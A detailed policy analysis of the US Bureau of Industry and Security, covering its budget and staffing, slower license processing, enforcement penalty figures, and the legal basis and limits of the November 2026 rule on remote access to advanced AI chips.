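In November 2026, officials disagreed publicly over who should make export decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months, but Commerce had not. Warren and Banks think Congress should have more oversight of export decisions with major security implications. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to investigate how Commerce approves chip sales but says he has confidence in Lutnick.

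Purpose affects how people judge the other four points. If BIS stopped every smuggled chip, Scott could call it a success, Huang might still think it had given up too many lawful sales, and a critic of the AI race could point out that American models were no safer.

Several of the views are compatible. Lawler's bill and Kessler's budget would work well together, since BIS would need staff to enforce a new power over cloud companies. Carson's group supports the budget and, in its *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, has also asked for a hearing on whether Nvidia knew about the diversion of its chips. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, supported more money for BIS in June 2025 but said the country also had to speed up its own research, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Someone could also consistently want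 BIS to control chip exports and another agency to oversee training. Warren came close to this in December, when she called for limits on AI development and treated the sale of chips to China as a separate matter.

Huang and the critics of the AI race might both welcome a smaller role for BIS, but he wants America to win the race, while they want governments to stop treating AI as a race. Kessler and Warren disagree about the facts. He says export enforcement is stronger than ever and lacks only resources, while she says the agency's work has ground to a halt under his leadership.

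## Staff, money and workload

Complaints that BIS lacks resources predate its current leadership. According to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024), Kessler's predecessor, Alan Estevez, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2024 that the licensing workload had doubled from roughly 20,000 applications a year in 2012 to more than 40,000, while the core budget had been flat since 2010. Because appointees of both parties have made this case, it is hard to dismiss as one official's excuse. But a bureau can be both underfunded and badly run, and extra money can be spent on the wrong things.

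### Where the earlier increases went

The June 2025 GAO audit is the best account of how BIS grew. BIS's appropriation roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, rising by $97 million. After inflation, the increase was 52 percent. Funded positions, including vacant ones, rose from 403 to 585.

Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which does not work on exports. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which handles licensing, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

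Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2023, the number of license applications that BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 to 174 for each Export Administration position. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. Some other work shrank, including requests to classify products, which fell by a third. But the license applications had probably become harder to review, since BIS introduced the chip rules and the controls on Russia in 2022.

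These figures are good evidence that Congress and BIS left the licensing side short of resources while the bureau as a whole grew. They don't show that licensing was already failing. The average application took about 40 days in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post, and 38 days in fiscal 2023.

GAO could not say how many people BIS needs, because BIS had not worked it out. The bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests for those years never mentioned the plan. Officials told GAO this was because the employees who had worked on it had left. In March 2024 Commerce staff wrote a new assessment calling for more enforcement and technical experts, but BIS did not give GAO the staffing model behind it. Officials blamed the "volatility in the fiscal environment" and said that spending limits often made them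 reduce their requests. Those limits can justify requesting less than the bureau needs, but they don't justify failing to calculate the need.

GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan and three changes to how BIS works with other agencies. Commerce agreed to all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists them as open. In April 2026, the administration asked Congress to nearly double the bureau's budget.

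### Requests and appropriations

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $191 million in fiscal 2024 and kept funding at that level for 2025. For fiscal 2026, BIS requested $303 million and 830 positions (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). House appropriators proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee proposed much less (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled nearer the Senate figure. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), by the trade lawyer Olga Torres, gives the enacted amount and the next year's request.

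| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2025 | Enacted (2024 level continued) | $191 million |
| 2026 | President's request | $303 million |
| 2026 | House committee bill | $303 million |
| 2026 | Senate committee bill | $211 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235 million |
| 2027 | President's request | $450 million |
| 2027 | House committee bill | $450 million |

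The last figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill provides no money unless it becomes law. House appropriators also backed the whole request a year earlier, but Congress enacted only 39 percent of the requested increase.

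The 2027 request would add $215 million. In his July testimony, Kessler said that enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Torres puts enforcement funding at about $255 million, so the two evidently count it differently, but even her figure is more than half the budget. Of the new domestic posts, 290 are for agents and 57 for people who would generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

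Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but even they would mostly work for enforcement, determining whether particular shipments had needed a license and serving as technical witnesses in criminal cases. Prosecutors need that work, but it does little for companies waiting for license decisions. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, makes the same point.

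### Departures since January 2025

BIS was losing staff while it was asking for more. By the end of February 2025, at least three senior career officials had left or planned to, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). They included Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on dual-use rules, and Eileen Albanese, the former head of its Office of National Security Controls. The third, Karen NiesVogel, had long planned to retire, so the change of government did not cause every departure.

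Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), reprinted by Transport Topics, gives the fullest account of the later losses. By April 2026 the bureau had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19 percent drop, according to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. This fits the GAO figures, since 585 positions less 52 vacancies leaves 533 employees, and 101 is 19 percent of 533.

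Bloomberg's reporters found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, using LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. Warren (2026), in her July letter to Lutnick and Kessler, wrote that the whole Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff.

The seniority of those who left is more worrying than the total. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025, and some were held by three people in that time. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers left. The International Policy Office, which worked with allies on controls, had no staff. About half of the roughly 85 people in the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services left or were forced out, undoing much of the growth that GAO had recorded there.

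A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked under Trump. Even if that is true, the bureau lost their knowledge, and quick corrections like the one BIS made to its memory-chip limits depend on people who know both the technology and the rules.

The bureau was hiring again by 2026. Bloomberg's source said the goal was to add 100 staff by July, and the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* refers to a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. The bureau may therefore have regained much of its lost headcount, but with more agents and fewer experienced licensing staff than before.

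### Slower decisions, and fewer of them

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in calendar 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, by two Gibson Dunn lawyers (Timura and Toussaint, 2026), describes recent processing times as the longest in more than 30 years. Warren blamed Lutnick and Kessler for the slowdown.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security also gives an average of 60 days for 2024, before either man took office. If that figure is right, 22 of the 24 extra days came under the Biden administration, before the staff losses. BIS does not explain the jump. One likely contributor is a 2024 rule on civilian firearms. The rule shortened the life of licenses and required more documents until BIS largely rescinded it in September 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review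 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The 60-day figure should be treated with some caution, because current officials benefit from showing that their predecessors were slow. In July 2026, Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report, which could confirm it.

The average also leaves out the applications that companies complain about most. It covers only applications BIS has processed, so one that has been waiting for a year doesn't count until BIS decides it. If officials set difficult cases aside and keep clearing easy ones, the average stays acceptable while the worst delays grow.

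Surveys of exporters suggest that this may have happened. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies reported applications pending for one to two years, and 56 percent of respondents said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before this administration. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other agencies that review exports. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found waits far longer than 38 days, in a sample that leaned toward semiconductor exports. Companies with stuck applications have more reason to answer such surveys, so the results are better evidence that long delays exist than of how common they are.

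Chip exports to allies slowed as well. Data from Semiconductor Industry Association members showed that licenses for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, about as long as applications for China took in 2022 (77 days). Bloomberg's source objected that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist, which would make these cases harder than most.

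The sources disagree about how much the number of processed licenses fell, mainly because they start from different years. The number fell 20 percent from 37,943 in fiscal 2023 to about 30,500 in calendar 2025. Warren gets the same percentage by comparing 2025 with the average for 2019 to 2023. Bloomberg's sources said the number fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025 alone, which would put the 2024 total at about 40,700, close to the workload Estevez had described.

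The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg pointed out that companies had sent in 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024. That explains part of the fall in decisions. But if decisions dropped by 25 percent, the queue must have grown, by roughly 4,000 applications if BIS had been keeping up in 2024.

Several things probably caused this. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 covered about 12 percent of the year. Soon after Trump took office, managers told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March. The administration also deliberately became stricter. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. But 2,100 licenses over four years is about 525 a year, while the yearly total had fallen by more than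 7,000 since fiscal 2023.

The loss of staff could roughly account for the rest. If Export Administration had about 175 people left, 30,500 applications would be around 174 per person, the same as in fiscal 2023. This estimate is rough because some of the departures came after 2025 and many people in the branch do not process licenses, but it suggests that the remaining staff were working at about the old pace.

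Senior officials' control over licensing may also contribute to the delays. Bloomberg reported that Kessler insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, and has a computer system for doing so. Earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the regulations give the post a defined role only in appeals. Companies that complained said he told them to call him to get a license approved. Several people said Lutnick often demanded the final say too. MarineLink reported similar staff complaints of micromanagement. A Bloomberg source close to the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said tighter control had not caused a backlog.

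BIS decides 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day. An under secretary who spent five minutes on each would need ten hours a day. Kessler presumably looks closely at only some of them, but officers cannot always know in advance which ones, so a right to veto could slow even the licenses he never reads. Hiring more officers would not shorten that wait.

### Tariff work in the licensing branch

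Export Administration also runs the bureau's import investigations, whose findings let the president restrict imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. In his second term, Trump has used this power to impose tariffs on steel, aluminum, copper, lumber, cars, trucks, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors. Kessler told the House that BIS had launched more than a dozen investigations, which the bureau says is more than under any earlier administration.

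Each Section 232 investigation needs people who understand an industry's suppliers, customers and technology, and so does writing export rules. Two of the directors who left had overseen tariff analysis. The 2027 request would add $20 million for Section 232 work, well above the $11.7 million for engineers, which suggests that the administration does not expect this work to decrease. Without a count of the hours staff have spent on tariffs, it is impossible to say how many licenses the work delayed. But a small branch can put off an ordinary license application more easily than a deadline set by a president's trade policy.

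BIS also kept surveying defense suppliers. The two surveys it began in fiscal 2025 covered munitions and the chemicals that go into medicines. BIS was still doing the sort of work behind the 2024 AI survey, but on other industries.

### What the penalty totals measure

Kessler seems to have a strong reply to the charge that BIS has stalled. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, while the bureau was shrinking. If better enforcement explains the increase, it also weakens the argument that BIS can't do more without a bigger budget.

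Most of the increase came from two cases, though. The Cadence settlement included a civil penalty of $95 million and a criminal fine of $78 million. A case about aircraft fraud and helicopter parts for the Philippines brought in another $75 million, nearly all of it a forfeiture by one man. Together, the two cases make up about $249 million, roughly three-quarters of the 2025 total. The Cadence figures overstate what the company had to pay, because BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until the company paid the criminal fine. Miller & Chevalier put the company's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

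The comparison with 2024 also makes 2025 look stronger, because 2024 was an unusually quiet year. In 2023 BIS had imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate alone. Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress that the settlement resulted from policy changes he had announced in June 2022 (Axelrod (2023)). Fiscal 2023 had also brought the most convictions and months of imprisonment in the bureau's history, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. In July 2026 Kessler said that BIS had already doubled the previous year's administrative penalties, but the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials would have done that by itself.

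Indictments are a better measure, since one large company cannot change the total much. They rose 45 percent, from 112 to 162, which is real progress but a much smaller rise. Few of the finished cases involved AI or chips. BIS lists 63 criminal sentences for fiscal 2025, not counting two that courts sealed. More than 25 concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition, and only two plainly concerned China's chip industry: the Cadence case and that of a man who had sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company. Cases take years to reach sentencing, so the small number in 2025 partly reflects what agents were investigating in 2022 or earlier. Still, Congress should not assume that every new agent will investigate illegal server exports.

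### What more money would buy

The argument for more agents is convincing. BIS says each agent handles 26 cases on average, plus 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. In 2024 the bureau had about 150 agents. Adding 290 would cut the average caseload by about two-thirds, to around nine, if the number of cases stayed the same. The actual drop would be smaller because agents with more time would find more violations, which is the purpose of hiring them. The benefit would come slowly, since new agents need time to learn export law, and it would depend on Congress funding them every year.

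Hiring more officers abroad may be the best use of money in the request. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, and officers at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. Kessler told lawmakers in June 2025 that the bureau had 12 such officers, according to Axios. That is about 135 checks each, or more than two a week, on top of their other duties. Only 54 of the checks came before a license decision, so BIS usually finds out whether a buyer is genuine after the goods have arrived. With more officers, it could visit more data centers before approving chip exports and make visits long enough to detect dummy servers like those described in the Super Micro indictment.

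Money could help licensing too, if any went there. The request works out to about $308,000 for each new engineer. At that rate, replacing the 40 or so people who left Export Administration would cost roughly $12 million a year, less than 6 percent of the increase BIS wants. Better computer systems might also be cheap by comparison, since the bureau asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 request to start modernizing them. The administration has asked for $179 million more for enforcement and chosen not to ask for these smaller sums, so it is hard to blame a tight budget.

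If reviews by Kessler and Lutnick are holding up licenses, more funding would not end those reviews. Congress could fund new licensing officers, but they would not quickly acquire the judgment of people who had spent a decade or more at the bureau. Congress also cannot tell whether 1,077 positions is the right number while Commerce refuses to produce the workforce plan that GAO requested. Kessler says he needs a far larger enforcement unit, which would mean thousands of people, but he has not published the calculation behind it.

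The bureau's new work on AI makes this harder to judge. BIS wrote the 2027 request about seven months before the remote access rule added to its licensing work. The diffusion rule would have added still more, and BIS issued it without a matching increase in staff.

Overseeing American AI developers would have taken much less work. Even if 15 companies had fallen under the 2024 reporting proposal, they would have sent no more than 60 full reports a year, which a dozen people could probably read carefully. But the 2027 budget request does not include staff to evaluate AI models, so BIS could double in size and still lack that expertise.

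## What export-control law can and cannot reach

More staff would not give BIS more legal power. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), BIS mainly controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. An item can be software, a commodity such as a chip, or technology, which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. ECRA also lets BIS require licenses for some activities of Americans when no item moves, but only for certain weapons, military and intelligence purposes.

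### Six cases

A distributor that ships an H100 from California to Shenzhen is exporting it and needs a license, which BIS presumes it will deny. The foreign direct product rule applies the same requirement to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan. When BIS grants a license, it can set conditions on what happens after delivery. In January 2026, when BIS relaxed its review policy for some chips, it capped total shipments of the product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and it required the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS can impose these conditions without separate power over cloud services because the exporter accepts them in return for the license.

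Under the EAR as most lawyers read them until November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent them to a firm in Shanghai, and neither the shipment nor the rental needed a license that BIS would enforce. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (July 2026) describes businesses that grew up to sell computing power from places such as Southeast Asia to customers who could not import the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie points out that BIS could have restricted such rentals through conditions on chip export licenses. But that works only for countries where the chips need a license, and in practice Malaysia was not one. BIS now claims that its remote access rule covers the Malaysian company's rental.

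If the same Shanghai firm rents chips in Virginia, ECRA does not reach the rental. The chips stay in the United States, and moving them from one American company to another is not an in-country transfer, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule covers data centers outside the United States. The finished model does leave the country when the firm downloads it to Shanghai, but BIS has treated the customer as the exporter in such cases, and in November it abolished 4E091, its special classification for model weights. The download might still need a license if the firm were on the Entity List or BIS had evidence of a prohibited weapons use.

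The law is therefore stricter about renting chips in Malaysia than about renting the same chips in Virginia. This difference may matter less in practice than it sounds. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably do rent chips in the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence at home.

An American laboratory that trains a dangerous model on its own chips in Texas also falls outside ECRA, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS could try to use its power over "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If BIS put some AI training methods on the control list, a laboratory might need a license before it showed them to a Chinese or Indian employee. But the license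 decision would depend on the employee's nationality, and a laboratory with an all-American staff could continue its training without a license. BIS could ask laboratories about their tests in 2024 only because it used the Defense Production Act.

Open model weights are harder to control. Posting weights on a public website makes them available abroad, which looks a lot like an export, but the EAR generally exclude information and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. BIS wrote that exclusion and could try to narrow it, as it did for encryption software, where some developers still have to notify the government when they publish their code. BIS would then face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech, though it did not decide whether the controls on it were lawful. Weights might get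 less protection, since people cannot read them as programmers read code. BIS avoided the question in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by controlling only certain closed-weight models.

Whether an engineer needs a license to give advice depends on what she says, to whom, and whether she is American. If she explains a controlled chipmaking process to a customer in Shenzhen by telephone, she exports technology. If she is American and helps an advanced Chinese chip factory, she needs a license under the October 2022 rules even if she uses only unregulated information. Part of BIS's May 2025 guidance on training Chinese AI models relies on the same power over Americans. But she does not need a license to tell a Chinese company how to organize a large training run if she uses published methods and has no reason to suspect a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.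 The controls on people's activities apply only to Americans, so they would not cover a Malaysian engineer.

### The cloud guidance

The legal argument about rented chips starts with a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion. BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service was not subject to the EAR. If the customer used the capacity to create controlled technology and sent it abroad, the customer was the exporter.

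BIS built on this twice, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who had access to customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting people use software over the internet was not an export if they could not download it. The firm credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. It also stresses that BIS wrote all three opinions for particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

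BIS treats some remote access as an export. If a Brazilian engineer reads a controlled design on a server in Texas, she receives the information in it, so the company that gave her access has exported technology. But a customer who rents an H100 receives only the results of its calculations. According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS also took the position in 2004 that a foreign national who only operates a controlled machine does not receive "use" technology. "Use" technology is the information needed to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish the machine, and a cloud customer learns almost none of it.

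The opinions are more than a decade older than the chip controls. In 2009 the main concern was who would be responsible for secret designs on a cloud company's computers, whereas now it is the computing power itself. BIS could have withdrawn the opinions in October 2023, when a commenter argued that cloud services could undermine its supercomputer controls, but it left them in place. Timewell, a company that sells export-compliance tools, quotes the agency's reply that it shared the concern and was still evaluating a possible "regulatory response".

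### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap by adding remote access to ECRA as a fourth kind of event. The House version defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction in another location. The bill would apply if the commerce secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would cover purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent access. Since every item in the United States is under US jurisdiction, the bill would cover the Shanghai firm's rental in Virginia as well as in Malaysia.

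The bill would authorize controls, but BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses need a license. The House text is broad enough to cover rented design software or almost anything else under the EAR. The Senate version, introduced in December 2025, is narrower. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, it covers items on the Commerce Control List that a "foreign person of concern" uses through a cloud infrastructure service, which would leave out most ordinary online software.

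The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current bill passed the House by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. Freshfields had thought it might pass as part of the annual defense bill, but on December 4 Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* listed three chip measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the final text, and Lawler's bill was not among them. One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, may achieve part of what Lawler's bill aims to do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The defense bill had not yet passed. Unless Lawler's bill passes before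 this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The remote access rule

BIS did not wait for the Senate. The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue, added section 744.24 to the EAR. This section contains the license requirement for hardware that a supplier knows will go to a foreign data center serving companies from Macau or D:5 countries, including companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It applies if the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for such companies. In H100s, the limit is:

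12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, would reach the limit. Nvidia's later B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach it. This is far less computing power than frontier training needs. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 12 days, but would need more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's reporting order. The low limit makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from renting many medium-sized clusters, but it also means that BIS will have to review many deals that have nothing to do with frontier models.

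TPP measures speed, not the total work a customer does. A Chinese customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a week appears to exceed it. It is unclear whose rentals BIS adds together. WilmerHale describes counting all covered companies' access together, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power for each group of related customers. An operator with many small Chinese customers cannot tell whether it is breaking the law without an answer to this question.

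An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites with physical or digital connections that share resources and workloads as one pool. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them without connecting the sites, and doing so could bring the sites within the definition.

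Several other provisions make the control hard to avoid:

- **Indirect customers.** BIS also counts computing power that a customer from elsewhere uses to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this means that exporters must investigate their customers further. A supplier may have to ask whether a Singapore start-up has Chinese clients of its own.
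- **Presumed knowledge.** The supplier must obtain information on how the foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If it cannot get enough, it can escape the presumption of knowledge only by resolving the doubt before shipping.
- **Foreign-made servers.** Companies can usually ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product. They can't do this with a server containing covered chips if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

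BIS reviews these license applications case by case, but it generally presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to import the same chips. It also exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items in an online store, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten notes that the explanatory text contradicts this exemption by suggesting that existing operators need a license after 90 days.

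The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. BIS considers each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Suppliers using the exemption for American-owned buyers must file monthly reports that include the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a new destination, but other law firms' summaries do not. Chips for the Emirates already needed licenses under the 2023 rules, which may explain the difference.

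The same rule tightened controls on foundries, which now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, because they cannot qualify as authorized.

### The legal theories behind the rule

Some parts of the rule are more legally secure than others. The five-country requirement is ordinary export control, because the supplier sends an item abroad and ECRA lets BIS require a license for that. A court would be very unlikely to find that BIS lacks this power.

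The license requirement on shipments to data centers also has a strong legal basis. If a supplier sends 1,000 H100s to Malaysia knowing that they will serve a company in Beijing, an item crosses a border, and BIS has long required licenses based on what the recipient will do with the goods, as it did in the 2022 supercomputer control. This is consistent with the 2009 opinion because the license covers the shipment, so BIS does not have to claim that the rental is an export.

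The harder case is a data center that already has its chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator imported 1,000 H100s in 2025 for local banks, and a Chinese AI company replaces the banks in 2027. BIS considers a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one an in-country transfer even if no chips move, so the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original shipment. Under the new rule, suppliers that ship without a license must tell recipients about the requirement.

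The best argument for this theory is the text of ECRA, which defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user and doesn't require the item to move. The Chinese company decides what the chips compute, so BIS can reasonably call it an end user. A narrower reading would also make the shipment control easy to evade, since an operator could import chips for local customers and replace those customers a month later.

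The opposing argument is that the operator is still the end user and still uses the chips to sell computing power, and that only the customer, who never possesses the chips, has changed. The 2009 opinion supports this reading, because BIS would have had little reason to say that a cloud provider transmits nothing to its user if each new user received a transfer. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old guidance significantly without fully overturning it. BIS may therefore have to argue both that renting out chips is not an export and that renting the same chips abroad to certain customers is a transfer.

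The weakest part is the requirement that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. These data centers may be continuing a service without any new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the legal prohibition that such a license would lift. The stated consequence of not getting one, quoted by Morrison Foerster, is that the data center could "face future export restrictions". BIS clearly can refuse an operator its next chips, so the threat may work even if the license requirement has no firm legal basis.

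BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023 its rules have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS now says that this always covered cases in which such a company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. A Chinese company that buys through a front is still the buyer, so that part is easy to accept, but the claim about remote users is much more doubtful. Exporters could fairly reply that BIS was still publicly considering, in that same rule, how to respond to cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A court might accept the new reading for future shipments but refuse to punish companies for past ones, because people need fair notice of what the law forbids.

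Opponents can also cite what officials and lawmakers said about the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale reports that BIS had advocated passing the bill, apparently on the premise that the statute needed to change. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said that when bad actors train models on such chips remotely, BIS "has no authority to require a license". These statements hurt BIS politically more than legally. Courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, and an agency may support a clearer law while believing that the existing one is enough. But since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and a reading that the agency rejected for years is less likely to persuade them.

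### Obstacles to a court challenge

A company that thought the rule unlawful would have trouble getting a court to rule on it. Businesses usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down rules that are arbitrary or go beyond the statute, but ECRA exempts BIS from that law's chapter on judicial review.

Two kinds of lawsuit remain, and both are difficult. A company could claim that BIS had violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no constitutional rights, so a Malaysian data center would probably lose. A company could also claim that BIS had acted entirely beyond its powers. In a June 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called that kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The company would generally have to show a plain violation of the statute,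 which the definition of in-country transfer makes hard to do.

A company could instead ignore the rule and argue in its defense that ECRA does not cover its conduct. A judge in a criminal case would have to decide that question, but willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take that risk. Suppliers also need BIS licenses every month for unrelated sales, and a foreign operator that fights the agency could be added to the Entity List.

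Companies are therefore more likely to seek changes by negotiating. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and can revise it without a new proposal. Before the rule came out, Export Law Blog questioned how BIS would ever find out that Chinese customers were using a server farm in some remote country. The duty to collect customer records helps with honest operators, but an operator that lies about its customers would be much harder to catch, even if the legal theory is sound.

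### Charging for licenses

The Trump administration has also tried to earn money from chip exports. ECRA forbids charging any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. These limits did not matter much while BIS issued licenses for free.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, in an arrangement tied to their export licenses. A company that cannot legally sell without a license has little choice about the terms, so the president's defenders could not convincingly call the agreement voluntary. Nor could they convincingly say that the companies paid for making sales and not for having their applications considered, because a payment that the government demands before it will grant a license is connected with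 its consideration of the application.

The constitutional objection is at least as serious. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbor charge on exported goods because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters used. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same flaw, since BIS does not do ten times as much work when Nvidia sells ten times as many chips. In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation putting the arrangement into effect. The arrangement was harder to challenge without a formal order to contest.

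In January 2026 the administration moved the charge from exports to imports. The president used Section 232, the law behind his tariffs on steel and cars, to put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Around the same time, BIS made testing by an independent laboratory in the United States a condition for licensing exports of such chips to China. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer therefore goes to the United States for testing, where the importer pays the tariff, and then on to China.

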